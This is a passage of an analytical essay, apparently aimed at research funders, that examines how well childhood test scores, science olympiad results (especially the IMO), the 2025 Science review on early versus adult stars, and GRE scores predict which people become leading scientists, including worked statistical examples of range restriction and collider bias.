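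The base rate for tenured professors is missing, but the two cut-offs can still be compared. Raising the cut-off from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 10,000 roughly triples the share of those selected who become tenured professors, from 3.4% to 10.8%. But the higher cut-off includes only 11 of the 340 future professors included by the lower one, or about 3%. For future professors at the top 25 universities, it includes 6 of 150, or 4%.

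These numbers are rough, and 340 may be too high. SMPY's top 1-in-100 group had average mathematics scores above 500, although 390 was enough to qualify, so it may have been more able than a typical 1-in-100 group. Even if the true number were half as large, the stricter cut-off would still miss more than nine in ten of these people.

A tenured post is also a much lower standard than a funder of exceptional researchers has in mind. Among the members who tested at the 1-in-10,000 level, Vanderbilt University names Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Susan Athey, who won the John Bates Clark Medal in economics. An individual test had identified Tao well before adolescence, so SMPY did not find him through an ordinary talent search. We can't estimate from a few famous names how often members do work at this level, and, as with Terman's group, laureates are so rare that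 a group of 501 would probably not include one.

Measuring coverage at that level would require childhood scores for every leading scientist. Many of today's leading scientists have none, because they grew up outside the United States or were already adults when the talent searches began.

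## What became of science olympiad medalists

Unlike childhood test scores, science olympiad results are public, and contestants come from more than a hundred countries. Researchers can therefore measure both the hit rate and the coverage of these results. The main evidence comes from the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, who traced the careers of mathematics contestants and later, with Yuyan Jiang, compared five olympiads.

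### How the mathematics olympiad works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Each country may send up to six students, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two days they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and can be solved without university mathematics. Each is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. About half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

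Each country chooses its own team, usually through a series of contests. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) describes the American system. Students who do well in an open competition take a harder exam, and the 500 best enter the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Further tests and training camps reduce these to six. In Brazil about 18 million pupils enter the national olympiad for public schools, while some other countries draw on a small group of enthusiasts. Making the team is much easier in some countries than in others, so a contestant's score is more informative than whether they competed.

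### From contestants to mathematicians

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. They looked up the competitors in a register of mathematics doctorates and a database of mathematical publications, so the results did not depend on who answered a survey. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field, and who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

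About 22% of the contestants had earned a PhD in mathematics, 1% had spoken at the congress and 0.2%, or roughly nine people, had won a Fields Medal. Higher scorers did better on every measure. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD, about 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Each point was also associated with a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal. Seven points, the value of one complete solution, therefore corresponded to an increase of about 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as the average contestant's chance of winning the medal. Points on the two hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the other four.

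The working-paper version, Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2018), reports that scores alone explained about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, which corresponds to a validity of about 0.28. Range restriction has probably lowered this figure considerably, because the contestants had already passed national selection. The criterion is also narrow, because about 13% of the medallists worked in academic fields other than mathematics and most of their publications there would not count.

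Olympiad scores predicted more than who would choose mathematics as a career. When Agarwal and Gaule looked only at the thousand or so contestants who had earned a mathematics PhD, each extra point still went with about 2% more publications and 4% more citations. Higher scorers also published more than lower scorers who had competed in the same year and earned their doctorate at the same university. This comparison is demanding because collider bias tends to hide the effect of ability among people admitted to the same university.

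Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with other mathematicians, using data on 89,068 people who earned mathematics PhDs between 1990 and 2010. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading departments. They published only slightly more than silver and bronze medallists, so a gold medal predicted exceptional achievement much better than it predicted ordinary productivity. However, Fields Medals are so rare that the comparison depends on a few people.

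The fifty-fold figure also applies only to gold medallists who went on to earn a mathematics PhD. The comparison included 145 of them, out of roughly 380 gold medallists in the full sample. If none of the others won a Fields Medal, a gold medallist at 18 was about twenty times as likely to win one as someone with a new PhD from a leading department. The fifty-fold figure is the right one for a funder choosing among people with doctorates, but for a funder choosing among school-leavers the right figure is twenty-fold.

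### Whether the medal itself helps

To find out whether medals themselves advance careers, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, a contestant with 30 points won gold and one with 29 won silver. Contestants can't aim for a cut-off, because they don't know where it will fall.

They combined the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs from all twenty years and compared contestants who scored within about nine points of a cut-off, adjusting for the tendency of higher scorers to do better. They estimated that a better medal raised the share with a mathematics PhD by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of about 28%. The margin of error was about 5 points either way, so the effect may well be zero. The estimates for publications and citations were also close to zero, but imprecise. These results make a large effect unlikely but don't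 rule out a small one.

Scores also predicted careers among people with the same medal. Gold medallists with more points were more likely to earn a doctorate, and had more publications and citations, than those with fewer. The same was true of bronze medallists, but the pattern was weaker among silver medallists. CVs usually mention the medal but not the score, so the score probably reflects something about the contestants themselves. Agarwal and Gaule call it talent, meaning a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether innate or gained through practice.

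The comparison doesn't measure how much it helps to reach the IMO, because contestants on both sides of a cut-off had trained for the contest, represented their country and gained a line on their CV. One example of how this can help is Yu Deng, who won gold for China in 2006 and a Fields Medal in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Amid Life's Chaos, a Meticulous Mathematician Finds Stability* (2026) reports that his performance got him into Peking University automatically, and that the olympiad made him think he might have a talent for mathematics, which he had not considered as a career before. A silver medal might have done the same for him, in which case the cut-off comparison would not measure this benefit at all.

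### Five olympiads and 126 prizes

*Finding Young Einsteins* extends the question to the olympiads in physics (founded in 1967), chemistry (1968), informatics (a programming contest, 1989) and biology (1990). Together with the IMO, these olympiads had 37,244 contestants up to 2022. Agarwal and colleagues matched the contestants against the winners of 126 scientific prizes from 2010 to 2023, choosing the prizes by how many views their Wikipedia pages get. All are great distinctions, but many are much less prestigious than a Nobel. The list includes the Nobel Prizes and the Abel Prize in mathematics, but also awards for younger scientists, some of which get as few as two views a day.

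Former olympiad contestants won 107 of the 2,124 awards, or 5%. IMO contestants won most of these 107 awards and 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. The table shows both coverage and hit rate, and also covers undergraduate alumni of ten leading universities, including Harvard, Cambridge and MIT.

| Group | Hit rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold medallists | 1 in 56 | Under 4% |
| All IMO medallists | About 1 in 130 | About 4% |
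| Medallists in any of the five olympiads | About 1 in 370 | 5% |
| Alumni of ten leading universities | About 1 in 4,100 | About 11% |

The olympiad coverage figures slightly overstate medallists' share of the prizes, because they count prizes won by any contestant, with or without a medal. The university figure is a share of prize winners rather than prizes, and some people won several. Even so, there is a clear trade-off between hit rate and coverage. IMO gold medallists have by far the highest hit rate, but a funder who backed only them would miss more than 96% of the prizes. The universities' alumni include more of the winners, but number over 800,000.

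Both olympiad figures probably understate what a funder could expect from today's contestants. The hit rate leaves out prizes won before 2010 and any that contestants have yet to win. Coverage is lower because many recent winners grew up before the olympiads had spread. The United States joined the IMO in 1974 and China in 1985, when the olympiads then running had about 345 contestants in total.

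### Checking the comparison with universities

Caltech had the highest rate of the ten universities, with one prize winner for every 862 students. By that measure, an IMO gold medallist was about 15 times as likely to win a prize as a Caltech student. But Agarwal and colleagues counted olympiad contestants from 1980 to 2003 and university students who enrolled from 1980 to 2009. Students who enrolled from 2004 to 2009 were still in their thirties in 2023 and had had little time to win a prize, so including them lowers the universities' rates.

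The distortion is fairly small. If every year's intake was the same size and nobody from those six years won a prize, leaving those years out would raise Caltech's rate to about 1 in 690 and reduce the gold medallist's advantage from 15 times to 12.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical comparison of all the groups at once, in which the bias seems to favour the universities. It includes 21,243 medallists, more than half of everyone who had competed by 2022, so many of them must have won their medals in the 2010s or later. These recent medallists count as failures, although some were still students.

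A more serious problem is that the university figures cover students of every subject, including those, such as history, that rarely lead to a science prize. In the regression, IMO gold medallists were 71 times as likely to win a prize as alumni of the ten universities. If only a third of those alumni had studied science, and all the prize winners came from that third, the medallists would be about 24 times as likely to win as the science students. Caltech is the fairest comparison, because most of its students study science or engineering. Gold medallists were 12 to 15 times as likely to win a prize as Caltech alumni, which is still a very large advantage for a nine-hour contest to predict.

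### Why mathematics predicts best

Medalists' chances of winning a prize differ greatly between olympiads. The next table gives each group's chance as a multiple of the average for the ten universities.

| Olympiad | Any medal | Gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 31 | 71 |
| Informatics | 11 | 18 |
| Physics | 3 | 4 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 5 |
| Biology | 1 | 0 |

Only the mathematics and informatics figures are clearly above the universities' average. The other figures depend on very few winners and could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues found one prize won by a former chemistry contestant and none by a biology contestant.

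Leaving academia does not explain why physics and chemistry medallists failed to win prizes. Agarwal and colleagues traced the 100 highest scorers in each olympiad in 2000 and found that 66% in physics, 66% in chemistry and 65% in mathematics had earned doctorates, compared with 48% in biology and 46% in informatics. A funder who judged the chemistry and mathematics olympiads by doctorates would therefore think them equally useful, although the chemistry olympiad is worse at predicting prizes.

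One likely reason is that mathematics contests, which need only pen and paper and have a longer tradition, draw more entrants in many countries than contests that need a laboratory. Medals are also easier to win in some subjects. About two-thirds of chemistry contestants and 60% of biology contestants win one, compared with half at the IMO.

The contests also differ in how closely they resemble research. IMO contestants write proofs, which is a large part of what mathematicians do. Biology contestants answer about 100 theory questions on topics from cell biology to ecology and carry out laboratory tasks whose subjects they know months in advance. This format rewards broad knowledge and careful preparation, but a biologist also has to choose a good question and design an experiment to answer it.

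Success outside mathematics may also depend more on equipment, colleagues and luck. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this explanation because IMO contestants have won prizes in other fields too. But they won only 11 of the roughly 1,500 prizes outside mathematics, which is too few to settle the question.

The choice of prizes may explain part of the gap. Mathematicians win about 600 of the 2,124 awards on the list, though they are surely a much smaller share of scientists, so a medallist who becomes a mathematician has more prizes to aim for than one who becomes a chemist. Mathematicians also win prizes young, while many laboratory scientists wait decades, and the first biology olympiad contestants were only about 50 in 2023. Agarwal and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only early and mid-career awards in biology and computer science. They did not do so for chemistry, whose olympiad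 is older but was small for many years.

Contestants from all five olympiads together won at most about 30 of the roughly 1,500 prizes outside mathematics, or 2%. This is the most useful figure for a funder whose field is another science.

### What mathematicians think of contests

Many mathematicians, including several who did very well at the IMO, warn that contests are unlike research. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told the 2001 contestants that they had been running a sprint and that research was a marathon. Terence Tao, who won IMO gold at 13 and later a Fields Medal, has also stressed how different the two are. Timothy Gowers, who also won both medals, has written that slow thinkers often make the deepest contributions.

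Agarwal and Gaule accept much of this. An IMO contestant knows that each problem has a solution, has an average of 90 minutes to find it, and works without books or colleagues. Mathematicians have to decide which problems are worth attempting, develop new concepts and form conjectures that may turn out to be false. They may also have to persist with a problem for years, which no olympiad could test. Maryna Viazovska, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, thought for several years about how to pack spheres in eight dimensions before she found the proof that made her famous.

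But a test can predict success in a job without closely resembling it, and IMO scores do predict research success. The two views are compatible because scores leave most of the variation unexplained. Successful mathematicians also mostly compare themselves with colleagues who are all good at solving problems, which makes that skill seem less important than it is (range restriction). And a speaker addressing teenagers who mostly haven't won gold has a good reason to reassure them that medals aren't everything.

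### The Fields medallists

The International Mathematical Union awards up to four Fields Medals every four years. Agarwal and Gaule counted 14 IMO medalists among the 26 mathematicians who won one between 1994 and 2018. That is 54%, compared with 12.6% for mathematics prizes in general.

The age limit explains some of the difference. Fields medallists must be under 40, so nearly all recent winners were teenagers when the IMO was well established. Winners of lifetime awards such as the Abel Prize are often much older, and many never had the chance to compete. In that respect, 54% is the better guide to how many top mathematicians the IMO now finds. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that the age limit also favours people who showed promise early, because someone who discovers mathematics at 25 has much less time to win a Fields Medal than someone who was training for olympiads at 14. The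 share of all great mathematicians the IMO finds, including those who do their best work after 40, is probably between the two figures.

The latest Fields Medals fit this pattern. Two of the four winners in 2026, Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had IMO gold medals, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026). Tsimerman had a perfect score in 2004. The other two winners, John Pardon and Hong Wang, never competed at the IMO. In 2022, at most two of the four winners had IMO medals, because Viazovska and June Huh had none. Between two and four of the eight winners across both years therefore had IMO medals.

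Quanta Magazine's *In Times of Scarcity, War and Peace, a Ukrainian Finds the Magic* (2022) describes how Viazovska dreamed of representing Ukraine and came 13th in the national contest in her last year at school. Only the top 12 went to the training camp from which Ukraine chose its six contestants. Deng failed to make China's team twice before he succeeded. If he had been a year older, he might have left school without a medal, and a search limited to medalists would have missed him too. A funder could find some of these people by also looking at national results, but its list would be much longer.

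Huh would not have been on any such list. He did badly on a mathematics test at elementary school and decided he had no talent for the subject, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ukrainian becomes second woman to win Fields maths medal* (2022). Pardon did not compete at the IMO, but as an undergraduate he published a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal. That paper was a stronger sign of research ability than any contest result, and it came only a few years after a contest result would have.

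Other people are missing from the medal lists because they never had a realistic chance to compete or did not want to. Women have historically made up less than 10% of IMO contestants. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 64% of the gold medallists in Agarwal and Gaule's study. Contestants from low-income countries also later published about a third less mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

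## The 2025 review that found child stars and adult stars are mostly different people

June Huh and Maryna Viazovska won Fields Medals without having won an olympiad medal. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that such careers are typical. The review combines 19 datasets on 34,839 leading adults in science, sport, chess, classical music and other fields.

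The review has three main conclusions. People who excel when young and people who excel as adults are nearly 90% different people. Adults who reached the very top had done worse early on than those who finished just below them. The top adults had also spent less of their youth practising their own discipline and more practising others. Güllich and colleagues therefore call top early performance "not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that aim to produce world-class adults. If they are right, a funder should ignore medals, or even prefer people without them.

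The total of 34,839 is less impressive than it sounds, because one dataset covers 20,040 scientists who had published at least 20 papers over ten years or more, a much lower standard than a Nobel Prize. If the total counts all of them, they make up more than half of it. They come from a study of when in a career people do their best work.

### The overlap formula

The best data are on sport. Of the athletes who had competed internationally as juniors, 18% later competed internationally at senior level, the open-age category in which most athletes peak in their twenties or thirties. Of the international seniors, 28% had been international juniors. A selector who backed every international junior would therefore be right 18% of the time and would miss 72% of the international seniors.

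Güllich and colleagues combine these two figures into one, the people who were stars at both ages as a share of everyone who was a star at either age. Their formula simplifies to:

overlap = 1 ÷ (1/hit rate + 1/coverage − 1)

Of every 100 international juniors, 18 reach the senior level. They make up 28% of the seniors, so the senior group has about 64 people. The two groups together contain 100 + 64 − 18 = 146 different people, of whom 18, or 12%, were in both. The review gives 13%, and rounding can explain the difference. The other 87% or 88% were stars at only one age, which is what "nearly 90% different" means.

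The formula gives low numbers even for very good predictors. If half the juniors became international seniors, and half the seniors had been international juniors, the overlap would be only 33%.

It is also hard to interpret when the two groups differ in size. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of earners in their mid-thirties are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so they would be 80% different even if every one of those children became a top earner. (Salary is also a poor criterion for researchers, since many of the ablest children in SMPY became academics.)

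Chess has a similar problem. Between 2001 and 2006, 77 players appeared in the world's top ten for under-14s. Only 26 players of any age appeared in the adult top ten between April 2015 and March 2024, so most of the 77 could not have reached it in that period, however well junior rankings predict adult strength.

### How strong a predictor can be and still give 90%

Suppose that early and adult performance have a correlation of 0.5 and both follow bell curves. People in the early top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. As adults they will average half that, about 1.3. The adult top 1% starts at 2.3, so about 13% of the early group will reach it. If we put 13% into the formula as both hit rate and coverage, the early and adult stars are 93% different people.

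| Correlation between early and adult performance | Early top 1% who reach the adult top 1% | Different people, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 63% |

An overlap of 10% to 13% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6, which most selectors would be very happy to have. Even with a correlation of 0.9, most child stars and adult stars would be different people.

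Güllich and colleagues report that in seven samples totaling 1.8 million athletes, international juniors were 49 times as likely as other athletes to become international seniors. They rightly see this as compatible with the small overlap between top juniors and top seniors. The next table applies the rates of 18% and 28% to 100,000 young athletes, assuming that 1% of them compete internationally as juniors.

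| | Become international seniors | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| International juniors | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 460 | 98,540 | 99,000 |

The juniors' success rate is 18%, which is 39 times the rate for everyone else (less than 0.5%). The review's figure of 49 is an odds ratio, which is 47 for this table. Most of the international seniors still come from the second row because it contains 99 times as many people.

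In a post discussed on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis accuses the review of a base-rate fallacy. He says it treats the small share of adult stars who had been young stars as evidence against early performance, although hardly anyone is a young star. That is a fair criticism of the review's advice to selectors. The overlap figures are still sound, and they are a useful warning, because a programme that takes only international juniors will miss 72% of future international seniors.

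### The evidence on scientists

The review's second conclusion, that the very best started more slowly, is more surprising, because a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 would lead us to expect the opposite. Güllich and colleagues support this conclusion with data on athletes, chess players and scientists, but the data on scientists cover their careers from university onwards, not childhood tests or school contests.

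The larger comparison is between 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry and 1,595 nominees who never won. It uses figures from Gingras and Wallace, who tracked these scientists' citation rankings over the 28 years before the prize or nomination. The laureates ranked below the nominees in the early years. The review shows this as a smoothed curve in arbitrary units, so the size of the gap is unclear.

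The laureates and the unsuccessful nominees also probably come from different periods. Nobel nominations stay secret for fifty years, and Gingras and Wallace's data end in 2007, so nearly all the unsuccessful nominees must date from before 1958. The laureates probably include winners up to 2007, because about 330 people had won the two prizes by then. The later laureates started out in much larger fields, where a young scientist had many more rivals for a high citation rank, so some of the gap may reflect the growth of science.

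The other comparison is between 45 German Nobel laureates and 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award who did not win a Nobel. The laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to get their first full professorship. The average difference was 0.41 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the laureate would have had the slower start about 61% of the time.

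With only 45 laureates, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The comparison may also mix generations. The data go back to 1945, but the national award is presumably the Leibniz Prize, which began in 1985. Some laureates may have been students decades before most of the Leibniz winners, when the chances of getting a scholarship or professorship were different.

The "less successful" scientists in these comparisons were good enough for a Nobel nomination or their country's highest award, so a funder would be happy to have backed any of them. Even if laureates do start more slowly than nominees, that is little help in choosing among ordinary applicants, few of whom will become either.

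The sports data are more extensive. Güllich and colleagues compare 508 world-class athletes with 420 who peaked at national level. The world-class athletes had placed lower in competitions during their early years.

The chess comparison has only 24 players. The 15 who reached the world's top three had a peak rating 48 points higher than the nine who peaked between fourth and tenth, but at 14 they had been rated 62 points lower. A player with a 62-point lead can expect to score about 59%, so the gap between these two groups of extremely strong children was modest. The review gives Viswanathan Anand as an example of a chess player who was unremarkable when young, but he won India's adult championship at 16.

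### How selection can reverse a relationship

Critics of the review think its negative relationship is mostly due to collider bias, which can appear when two things both affect who gets into a sample. *Collider bias*, a set of statistics notes, gives an example from Sackett's 1979 study of 257 hospital patients. Those with a disease affecting movement had about four times the odds of also having a respiratory disease. Among 2,783 people from the general population, the two diseases were unrelated. Both diseases put people in hospital, so looking only at hospital patients created a link between them.

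Selection can also turn a positive link into a negative one. Imagine 1,000 scientists, 100 of whom become well known early in their careers. Thirty of these 100 later make a great discovery, and so do 90 of the other 900. The scientists who became well known early are therefore three times as likely to make a great discovery (30% versus 10%).

Suppose a prize committee nominates everyone who became known early and everyone who made a great discovery, then gives the prize to the discoverers.

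| | Known early | Not known early | Share known early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize winners | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Unsuccessful nominees | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Never nominated | 0 | 810 | 0% |

Early fame went with success, but comparing only the winners with the unsuccessful nominees hides this. The winners had much slower starts because the unsuccessful nominees could get onto the list only by being known early. The comparison also leaves out the 810 scientists who had neither early fame nor a discovery.

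Real committees are less crude, but being well known surely helps a scientist get nominated. The German comparison could have the same bias if the national award favours people who rose quickly. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* raises the same doubt with an example from basketball, where short players seem to do well in the NBA. Height is a huge advantage, but a short player has to be exceptionally good in other ways to get into the league.

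The researcher Michel Nivard concluded in a formal critique that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, but that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association" (quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*, a Danish blog post). Dimakis makes the same criticism, calling the effect Berkson's paradox.

*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, tests the idea with simulations and long-term records of chess players and athletes. In both, selection alone could make a helpful predictor look weak or even harmful among world-class adults. The result depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

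### Whether the review has an answer

Güllich and colleagues expected some readers to suspect a statistical artefact, either range restriction or regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones). They reply that neither could make the relationship negative, or link the same kind of practice to better results among juniors and worse results among adults.

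They are right that range restriction normally weakens a correlation without reversing it. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* reports that some researchers have misread such weakened correlations, concluding from the lack of a strong link between cognitive ability and skill among experts that ability plays no role in becoming an expert. But collider bias can reverse a correlation, and their reply does not address it. *Science* appears not to have published a formal comment on the review or a response from its authors.

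A better defence came up in a discussion of Dimakis's post on the forum Hacker News. One user objected that the review seems to select people only for their adult performance, whereas Berkson's paradox arises only in a sample selected on both early and adult performance. Another user, MontyCarloHall, replied that the review seems to include people who were elite at either age.

The objection is correct for chess. Güllich and colleagues chose those players by adult ranking alone, so chance and the different decades in which the players grew up are better explanations. But the objection is wrong for the Nobel nominees, because early fame could have helped them get into the sample.

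Early performance can also look harmful in a sample chosen only on adult results, if something else affects success much more. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 scientists have a strong start, which adds 5 points to their later success, and that one scientist in 1,000, whatever their start, gets lucky, which adds 10 points. The 100 most successful scientists will be the lucky ones, and on average only one of them will have had a strong start. The next 999 will all have had strong starts. A strong start helped everyone who had one, but it is much rarer at the very top than just below. Something like this could happen in science, because research output has a long upper tail.

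Laureates may therefore really have had slower starts than nominees, and a slow start could still be a disadvantage.

### Choosing people just below the top

Güllich and colleagues advise selectors to look for young people who perform above average but not at the top, and who have practised several disciplines. We can use the correlation of 0.5 to work out what the first part of this advice would mean in a pool of 10,000 people, 100 of whom will reach the adult top 1%.

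| Early performance | People | Future top 1% | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| Next 9% | 900 | 39 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 48 | 0.5% |

The group just below the top 1% includes three times as many future stars, but each person in it is only a third as likely to become one. A programme with 100 places should therefore fill them from the top 1%, while one with 1,000 places can take both groups and include about half of the future stars.

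The review has a stronger argument about incentives. If elite programmes select on early results, parents and teachers will push children to specialise years before selection. Early results will then partly measure who began intensive training first, which may make them a worse predictor.

### Breadth and specialisation

The third conclusion is that early breadth is associated with world-class performance. The evidence is strongest in sport, where Güllich and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of 7,365 athletes. World-class athletes had started their main sport later and practised it less than athletes who peaked at national level. On average, they had spent nine years of childhood and adolescence playing two other sports. They had practised other sports about half a standard deviation more than national-level athletes, so a randomly chosen world-class athlete would have done more of this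 practice than a randomly chosen national-level one about 64% of the time.

Among juniors the pattern was the reverse. The best juniors had started their main sport earlier and had practised it more and other sports less. This is plausible because a 14-year-old who has swum seriously for eight years has a large head start on one who has swum for two. If they swim equally fast, the one with less training probably has more room to improve. Even a selector who doesn't accept the rest of the review can use this by asking how much training went into a result.

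It is much less clear that breadth makes people better. An athlete who split her childhood between three sports and still reached the national team is probably unusually talented, while one who trained in a single sport from age five could have got there with less talent. Among elite athletes, breadth may therefore be a sign of talent even if it does nothing to improve performance. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but as Semafor's *Late bloomers tend to outperform child prodigies, study says* (2026) notes, nobody can randomly assign children to such lives.

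Güllich and colleagues suggest three ways breadth could help, which they present as hypotheses for future research. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find one that suits them, may become better at learning, and may run less risk of burnout or injury.

The review reports a slightly larger effect of breadth for scientists than for athletes, at 0.58 of a standard deviation for scientists. Part of the evidence is the German comparison, in which the Nobel laureates had more experience of other disciplines and of jobs outside science. This may be the same finding as their slower rise to a professorship, since years spent in another field usually delay a professorship. Among athletes, Güllich and colleagues found that breadth and slow early progress were closely linked.

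The rest comes from a study of 510 Nobel laureates and 2,900 members of Britain's Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences. The laureates had more outside pursuits, such as music, art and crafts. But the study included adult pursuits, so it is weak evidence about childhood. Biographers also write much more about Nobel laureates than about other academy members, so a laureate's hobbies are more likely to be on record.

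Two other studies in the review are about breadth in adult work. Simonton analysed 911 operas by 59 famous composers. An opera tended to be less successful if its composer had already written many in the same genre, and more successful if the composer had written a lot of music across all genres. Liu and colleagues studied film directors, artists and 20,040 scientists with at least 20 papers each, and found that runs of high-impact work tended to follow several years of work on varied subjects.

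Liu and colleagues' result is the most relevant to a funder of researchers. They compared different periods in the same person's career, so greater talent among people with broad interests can't be the whole explanation. The result doesn't prove that variety caused the later success, because a scientist who has just found a promising problem may both stop exploring and start producing better work. But it is a good reason not to mark applicants down for having worked in several fields.

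## Predicting which doctoral students become leading researchers

By their mid-twenties, doctoral students have chosen a field, finished a degree and been admitted to a department. Selectors can look at their university grades, subject test scores and perhaps a first paper, none of which exist for a thirteen-year-old. But students in the same department have all passed the same selection steps, so they tend to differ less on these measures. This range restriction makes it harder to tell which of them will do best.

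### Students at leading science departments

SMPY, the study of precocious children, also follows a group recruited in graduate school. In 1992 its researchers surveyed 714 American citizens who were in the first or second year of a doctorate in science, engineering or mathematics, all at American universities ranked in the top 15 for their subject. Nearly half were women, because the researchers invited every woman in each programme and then an equal number of men. The students gave their GRE scores and filled in long questionnaires about their interests, values, personality and use of time.

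McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, followed up the students 25 years later and found all but 24. They counted people as leaders if they had tenure at a major research university, 75 publications, 20 patents, $2.75 million in federal research grants, or a senior post in government or at one of America's 500 largest companies. They also counted eight people with comparable achievements, including an astronaut, for a total of 152 leaders, or 21% of the group. The median leader had 62 publications and an h-index of 23 (23 papers with at least 23 citations each), so a funder of exceptional researchers would set a higher standard.

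The leaders' GRE scores were no better than the others', but the test could hardly have shown a difference, since the average on the mathematical part was 742 out of 800 and about three in ten of the men had the maximum. School honours and gifted programmes did not distinguish the leaders either.

The clearest differences were in interests and working habits. The table gives the gap between leaders and the rest in standard deviations.

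| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in scientific work, in graduate school | 0.30 | No clear gap |
| Valuing theory and the search for truth, in graduate school | 0.27 | No clear gap |
| Hours of research and study, in graduate school | No clear gap | 0.42 |
| Hours of leisure, in graduate school | −0.35 | No clear gap |
| Hours of work, in their mid-thirties | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Future leaders of both sexes also described themselves as more self-confident and dominant.

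A gap of 0.30 is of limited use to a selector. About 26% of the men became leaders. If scores follow bell curves, a funder that backed only the 20% of men with the strongest scientific interests would have seen about 35% of them become leaders.

Even that may be optimistic, because McCabe and colleagues compared leaders with the rest on about 130 questionnaire scales and items, separately for men and women. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce about six differences for each sex. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the overall pattern than on any single result, but nobody has tested the pattern on a second group of students.

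In their mid-thirties, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4, while female leaders worked 51.9 and other women 46.0. These gaps are too large to be chance. But most of them had been in their careers for several years by then, and people in demanding research posts work long hours partly because of the post. The figures would therefore be less useful to a funder assessing students at 25 than they seem.

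### What admission tests predict

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results from 1,753 samples totalling 82,659 graduate students. The GRE had general tests of verbal, quantitative and analytical reasoning, and subject tests of what applicants knew about their field.

The next table gives the average correlation in the original studies, with a corrected figure in brackets. Where the data allowed, Kuncel and colleagues corrected for range restriction in the test scores and for error in measuring the outcome. They did not correct undergraduate grades for range restriction, so the bracketed figures understate how well grades predict compared with the tests.

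| Outcome | Quantitative test | Subject test | Undergraduate grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.28 (0.30) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.35) |
| Completing the degree | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.39) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Publications and conference papers | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) | No data |
| Citations | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) | No data |

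The corrections make a large difference to some of these figures. Professors often disagree about the same student, and allowing for this raises the correlation between the quantitative test and faculty ratings from 0.25 to about 0.35. Allowing for range restriction then raises it to 0.47.

The tests predicted professors' opinions about twice as well as they predicted citations. If the subject test has a validity of 0.24 for predicting citations, about 19% of applicants who scored in its top tenth would end up in the top tenth for citations, compared with 10% of applicants chosen by lottery.

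The research figures also rest on narrow evidence, since all the citation data and most of the publication data come from a single 1966 report on applicants for American government fellowships. Subject tests predicted every outcome in the table better than the general tests did, probably because they measure knowledge that students go on to use. But they do not seem to predict later research better than IMO scores do. Contestants' IMO points had an uncorrected correlation of about 0.28 with their later publications and citations in mathematics, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 for the subject test. This comparison is rough because the two groups are very different.

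### The dispute over physics admissions

Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, concluded that the GRE poorly predicts even who finishes a doctorate. They obtained records of 3,962 students who entered 24 American physics programmes between 2000 and 2010, about one in eight of all entrants in those years. They estimated how a student's chance of finishing varied with test scores, undergraduate grades, sex, race, citizenship and the rank of the programme.

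American women at the 90th percentile of the quantitative test were 12 percentage points more likely to finish their doctorates than similar women at the 10th percentile, and the gap among men was 9 points. On the physics test, the gap between students at those percentiles was 7 points, which could have been due to chance. Students with perfect undergraduate grades were 12 to 14 points more likely to finish than students whose average was a full grade lower.

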